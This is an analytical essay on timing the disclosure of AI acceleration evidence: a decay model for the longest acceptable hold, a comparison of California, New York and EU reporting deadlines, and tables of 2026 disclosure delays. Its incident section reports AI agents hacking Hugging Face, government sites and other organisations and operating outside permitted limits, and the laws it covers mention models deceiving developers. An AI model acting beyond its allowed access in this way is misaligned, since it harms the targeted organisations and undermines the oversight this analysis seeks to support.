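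Evidence of AI acceleration does not fit the model's central assumption, because it accumulates in a company's records whether or not a government acts. Holding back reassuring results would not produce more of it. The model fits better if the uncertain technology is the government's response to acceleration. For example, several governments might be considering the same system of laboratory inspections, each hoping to learn from another's experience. A monitor of those inspections should then publish failures immediately, but might hold back news of success so that other governments don't wait for it before acting.

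A short response window removes the reason for that delay. If the window in the example averages 12 months, waiting is worth only about 0.39 even when the designer publishes good news immediately, because the window may close while a government waits. Acting now is still worth 0.6, so no government would need extra encouragement to go first. Withholding the news that inspections work would only deprive undecided governments of a reason to adopt them while they still could.

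## Setting deadlines for release, and what the record of 2026 shows

A monitor that holds back a finding should set a release date at the start. Otherwise it can always justify another week of checking, because a single week rarely does much harm. It can choose the date using the response-window model, which gives the share of a response's value lost to a delay of any length.

### The longest acceptable hold

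Suppose the monitor is willing to lose at most a share s of the response's value. If the window lasts W on average and closes at a constant rate, a hold of length d loses 1 − exp(−d/W). The longest hold that stays within the limit is therefore

d = −ln(1 − s) × W

For a loss of 5 percent, −ln 0.95 is about 0.051, so the hold can last about a twentieth of the average window.

| Average window | Longest hold for a 1% loss | Longest hold for a 5% loss | Longest hold for a 10% loss |
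|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1 day | 5 days | 10 days |
| 12 months | 4 days | 19 days | 38 days |
| 36 months | 11 days | 56 days | 115 days |

The formula is an illustration, like the model behind it, and the 5 percent is a policy choice. A monitor can test that choice by comparing what a hold costs with what it might save. Suppose a check has a probability q of exposing an error, and retracting a published finding would do harm C. If V is the expected value of publishing at once, the hold is worthwhile only if

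q × C > V × (1 − exp(−d/W))

If the check exposes an error 20 percent of the time, a hold that loses 5 percent of V is worthwhile only if a retraction would do harm worth more than a quarter of V. Retracting a finding does less harm if the monitor called it provisional from the start, so a hold is then harder to justify.

A monitor that is unsure how long the window will last should average the losses under each possible length rather than average the lengths. If the average window is equally likely to be 12 months or three months, and a response takes three months, a hold of about ten days loses 5 percent.

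Everyone who handles the finding before it reaches the responder uses up part of the same allowance. If a company reviews an evaluator's draft for 19 days, the evaluator then spends 19 days on its own checks, and a ministry takes another 19 to pass the result on, each could say it had kept to the 5 percent limit. With a 12-month window, though, the three delays together reduce the value of a response by 14 percent.

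### What the legal deadlines cover

Three sets of rules already set deadlines for AI developers to report serious events. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The law applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations.

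New York's RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) uses the same definition of an incident but allows only 72 hours to report one. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the final amendment on 27 March 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so its deadline did not apply to any disclosure in 2026.

In the European Union, the safety chapter of the code of practice for general-purpose AI, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), sets the deadlines by type of harm. The code is voluntary. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies may show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission could enforce against them from 2 August 2026.

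The last column of the table applies the maximum-hold formula in reverse. It gives the shortest average window for which waiting the full time would reduce a response's value by no more than 5 percent.

| Rule | What starts the clock | Time allowed | Shortest average window for a 5% loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, critical safety incident | The developer discovers the incident | 15 days | 10 months |
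| New York, critical safety incident | The developer determines that it occurred, or learns facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours | 2 months |
| Both states, imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer discovers the risk | 24 hours | 3 weeks |
| EU, serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The developer becomes aware of its model's involvement | 2 days | 6 weeks |
| EU, serious cybersecurity breach | As above | 5 days | 3 months |
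| EU, death | As above | 10 days | 6 months |
| EU, serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | As above | 15 days | 10 months |
| Both states, summaries of risk from internal use | Calendar | 3 months | 5 years |
| EU, updated report on a company's most capable models | Calendar | 6 months | 10 years |

When a deadline starts can matter as much as how long it is. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the amended act, the 72 hours start when a developer concludes that an incident has occurred or when it knows enough to reasonably believe one has, so it can't put off the deadline just by delaying its formal conclusion. California's law refers only to "discovering" the incident, which leaves more room to argue about when the developer knew.

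None of the incident deadlines covers evidence of acceleration, so a laboratory could double its pace of research with AI and have no incident to report. In both states, a critical safety incident must involve death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. A catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

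The closest either state comes to covering acceleration is requiring large developers to send a summary of risks from internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule. California lets the developer set any alternative schedule, while New York requires the state office to agree to it. A company would mention acceleration only if its own assessment linked it to a catastrophic risk. Both states also require a public report when a developer makes a new model available to others, but not when its staff start using one for research.

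The EU code comes closer. It lists the ability to automate AI research among the possible sources of systemic risk. Before selling a model, a company must tell the EU's AI Office how it uses the model to develop other models and how it plans to improve the model over the next six months, including with AI. If new developments seriously undermine its case that the risks are acceptable, the company must update its report "within a reasonable amount of time" and share the update within five business days of approving it internally. The code sets no fixed deadline for approving the update after the company learns of the development, so a slow internal review could use up most of a short response window.

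Chan and colleagues conclude that the mandatory frameworks either cover the internal use of AI in research inadequately or don't specify which indicators companies must report. They cite New York's act as it stood before the amendment, but the amended act doesn't name any indicators either. They suggest requiring companies to send governments and auditors standard figures, such as the fraction of research contributions that AI produces and the rate at which algorithms become more efficient. With such figures, a law could set a deadline for acceleration data, counted from the date a figure changes.

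Even a prompt report may reach few of the people who could respond. California and New York both exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from public-records requests. New York's office may pass them to other government bodies, and from 2028 it will publish an annual report with anonymised totals. California's first annual report on incidents is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

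The EU's incident rules offer a useful template for releasing uncertain evidence of AI acceleration. In its first report, the company must give the dates, the harm, the model involved and its response, and state which facts it doesn't yet have. A root-cause analysis can come later. The company sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

### How old the published acceleration data were

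No legal deadline governed the acceleration data that companies released in 2026, so the release dates reflect the companies' own choices. Anthropic published figures in June and September, OpenAI published a report on research acceleration in September, and in May METR's *Frontier risk report* described the use of AI inside several companies. The table's dates for these reports come from Chan and colleagues, and each period is assumed to have run to the end of its last month.

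| Report | Evidence | Period covered | Published | Age of the newest data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, *Frontier risk report* | How companies use AI internally | February to March 2026 | May 2026 | 1 to 2 months |
| Anthropic, June | AI's share of approved code | January 2025 to May 2026 | June 2026 | Up to 1 month |
| Anthropic, September | Share of research that AI completes under high-level supervision | March to August 2026 | September 2026 | Up to 1 month |
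| OpenAI, September | Research automation inside the company | Not given | September 2026 | Unknown |

Anthropic's newest figures were therefore fairly recent. The maximum delay for METR's report, two months, would reduce the value of a response by 15 percent if the window for responding averaged 12 months, and by 49 percent if it averaged three. METR had to collect information from several companies, which may explain some of the difference in delay.

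The latest figure doesn't show how long earlier ones went unpublished. The share of research that AI completed at Anthropic rose from 1 to 26 percent between March and August (Mint dates the starting figure to February). If it rose by five percentage points a month, it passed 10 percent in May. In that case, a responder who would have started preparing at 10 percent learned of it four months late. After that delay, a response loses 28 percent of its value with the longer window and 74 percent with the shorter one.

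However, Anthropic may not have had the May figure in May. A company can develop a measure in August and apply it to old records, so it wouldn't have the result until August. A published series should therefore give both the month each number describes and the date the company first calculated it, so that outsiders can tell whether the company measured late or published late.

Four reports are also too few to establish a pattern, and they include only data that someone chose to release. If a company calculated an alarming figure and never published it, there would be no lag to measure.

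### How long companies took to disclose incidents

Security incidents are better documented because they happen on specific dates and affect people outside the company. The table draws on Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), which runs to 24 October, and Reuters' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, which reconstructs the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The last column shows the number of days from the start of each incident until the public learned that an AI model from the named company was involved or suspected.

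| Incident | Occurred | Discovered | Private notice | Public disclosure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 18–19 July | About 20 July | 21 July | 10 days |
| Australian Medicare statistics portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | No date given | By 24 September | 24 September | 98 days |
| Three companies (Google's Gemini) | May | No date given | No date given | 18 September | 110–140 days |
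| Three organisations (Anthropic) | No date given | No date given | No date given | 30 July | Unknown |
| Philadelphia police website (Anthropic) | 18 July | No date given | No date given | 9 October | 83 days |
| Canadian government archive (suspected OpenAI) | 28 May and 9 June | No date given | 28 September | 28 September | 123 days |

Apart from the Hugging Face attack, every incident with a known date took more than 80 days to become public. A 98-day delay like the Medicare one would reduce the value of a response to acceleration by 24 percent if the average window were 12 months, and by 66 percent if it were three months.

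The Hugging Face incident took much longer to find than to announce. Seven or eight days passed before OpenAI's staff noticed signs of the attack in the company's records, and the public announcement followed two or three days later. Reuters' sources said that OpenAI often runs several tests at once and that its employees cannot always keep up with the data. OpenAI said the account contained "several inaccuracies" but did not specify them.

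OpenAI would have met both California's 15-day limit and the EU's five-day limit for cybersecurity breaches if each had applied, because both limits run from discovery. A disclosure deadline does little to speed up detection unless the developer must also look for problems. The EU code partly addresses this by telling companies to search media reports, research papers and incident databases, and to make it easy for outsiders to report problems.

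The ten-day figure also depends on which event counts as the start. OpenAI's systems had been active outside their permitted limits for two months before the attack, according to a New York Times article in The Indian Express. Measured from the start of that activity, the delay was more than two months. Delays in disclosing evidence of acceleration are similarly hard to measure, because a gradual rise has no obvious start date.

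Disclosure by one organisation seems to have helped others find their own problems. Hugging Face reported on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it. Two people told Reuters that OpenAI realised only afterwards that its own agent was responsible, although Reuters couldn't establish what led OpenAI to search its records. Meta announced a similar incident on 5 August, and the testing company involved said the incident arose from an issue Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. A laboratory that publishes an early finding of acceleration could likewise prompt others to check their own data.

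### Reasons for delay, and the criticism

OpenAI said in September that it was notifying affected organisations in stages, starting with those whose security its models might have bypassed or whose services they might have disrupted. By then it had notified dozens. According to a statement quoted by thezvi, it aimed to give each organisation the facts and "defer to them on if and when to make the incident public." In the meantime, it published anonymised summaries.

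The scale of the review plausibly explains some of the delay. thezvi cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were together examining tens of thousands of possible incidents. Anthropic found its three July cases by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs. Google, by contrast, disclosed the Gemini incidents after The Wall Street Journal asked about them.

Critics objected to how long disclosure took and who controlled it. Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister, said that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the Medicare incident, and he announced the incident himself after speaking to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. thezvi reports Mackenzie Arnold's objection that other reporting systems allow at most 90 days and almost never let the affected organisation decide, partly because the company responsible could pressure it to stay silent. thezvi also complained that OpenAI repeatedly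 released such news on Friday afternoons.

OpenAI's policy of deferring to victims makes some sense for a security breach, because the victim may need to fix its systems before others learn of the weakness. Data about a laboratory's own pace of research involve no outside victim, so this reason doesn't apply to them. The anonymised summaries are the more useful precedent, because a laboratory could likewise report a speed-up without revealing its methods.

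Outside investigators can also be slow because their access is limited. OpenAI let three researchers from METR and Redwood Research examine its records of the July attack, but only in its offices and only records from the week of the attack. The researchers spent six days there over three visits, starting with a two-day visit on 29 July. Ajeya Cotra of METR said their view changed "in big ways" during that time, and they understood some central facts only on the last day, in mid-August.

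A check can therefore change a finding substantially, which supports briefly delaying its release. But six days of work took more than two weeks to complete, nearly all of the 19 days that a 12-month window allows. Continuous access would have shortened the check without making it less thorough. OpenAI also told the public about the incident before the investigation finished. It announced the incident in July and published a technical report in August, when the researchers published theirs.

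Incidents are still an imperfect guide to how quickly a company would disclose acceleration. An outsider can discover a break-in, as the research laboratory Transluce did with the attempts on the Canadian archive, but the company may be the only one able to see that its research has sped up. It might also need longer to establish a trend and its cause than to confirm an intrusion. But it would not have to trace and notify dozens of other organisations, as OpenAI did, before publishing a figure about itself.

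The incident table could also make companies look quicker to disclose incidents than they are, because it contains only those that became public by 24 October. Any May incident that was still secret on that date had already gone longer without disclosure than any dated incident in the table.

### A release procedure

A monitor can keep its holds short and open to inspection by keeping a record with six entries. Suppose an independent evaluator with access to a laboratory's experiment records finds on 1 March that the laboratory is improving its training methods twice as fast as in the previous autumn, and that AI agents account for most of the difference. The records may contain duplicates, which would exaggerate the speed-up. Before doing anything else, the evaluator completes the first five entries.

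| Step | The evaluator's entry |
|---|---|
| Record the date | Data to 28 February, first analysed on 1 March, with a timestamp from an outside body |
| Estimate the window | Equal odds of an average of 3 or 12 months, so ten days is the longest hold for a 5% loss |
| State the reason for the hold | Remove duplicate entries and recalculate, which should take nine days |
| Set an expiry date | 11 March, even if the check is incomplete |
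| Name what ends the hold early | The check finishes, the finding leaks, or the laboratory starts using a more capable model for research |
| Explain the hold afterwards | Due within a week of publication |

The check ends on 10 March and lowers the estimated speed-up from 2 to 1.7 times. The evaluator publishes that day, without waiting for its quarterly report, as an out-of-cycle rule would require. A week later, it explains that it held the finding for nine days, which reduced a response's expected value by about 4.7 percent, and describes what the check changed. Officials would probably have prepared in the same way for either estimate, so the delay achieved little in this case, though the evaluator could not have known that on 1 March.

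Recording the wrong date would make the whole procedure unreliable. An analyst might notice the pattern in mid-February, using January's data, while the evaluator dates the finding from a manager's approval on 1 March. By publication, the hold would have lasted more than three weeks, but the evaluator would have recorded only nine days. The evaluator could prevent this by adopting New York's rule and counting the hold from when anyone on its staff has enough facts for a reasonable belief.

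The window estimate is easy to manipulate because nobody can check it directly. An evaluator that wanted more time could assume an average of 36 months and allow itself to hold a finding for 56 days. Evaluators should therefore agree on a range with officials before they have a finding to release, and revise it when the finding arrives, because evidence of faster progress suggests a shorter window. If the window closes when AI reaches a certain capability, doubling the pace of progress cuts a 12-month average to six months and the longest hold from 19 days to nine.

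A reason such as "quality control" could justify a hold of any length. The evaluator should name the check and say which result would change the finding. If the laboratory objects that publication would expose trade secrets, the evaluator can remove them and publish the rest. SB 53 sets a helpful standard. A developer that redacts a required document must describe the kind of material it removed and why, as far as the concern behind the redaction permits, and must keep the full version for five years.

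Expiry dates fail when people extend them. If the laboratory asked on 10 March for another two weeks and the evaluator agreed, the hold would last 24 days and the loss would rise to about 12 percent. The evaluator might also have no choice, because its contract could require the laboratory's consent to publish. It should settle who controls publication before it starts work. Under the EU code, outside evaluators should keep control over publishing their findings, and a contract could give the evaluator the same control. The evaluator would then publish on 11 March with a note that the check for duplicates was incomplete.

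An event can end the hold early only if the evaluator hears about it. The laboratory might start using a more capable model on 4 March and say nothing, so the contract should require it to give notice that day. The triggers should also be events that the evaluator and an outsider can both confirm. If a trigger were so vague that any rumour could end the hold, someone who wanted the unchecked figure published could start a rumour.

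Explanations written afterwards can mislead if they cover only the findings that survive the check. The evaluator should also report the findings it abandoned, with their dates and the errors it found. The full record shows how often the checks expose a serious error, which is the probability q in the test of whether a hold is worthwhile. If q turned out to be one in 20 rather than one in five, a nine-day hold would be justified only if a retraction did harm equal to about 93 percent of the value of publishing at once. In that case, the evaluator should stop holding findings for this check and publish them as provisional on the first day.
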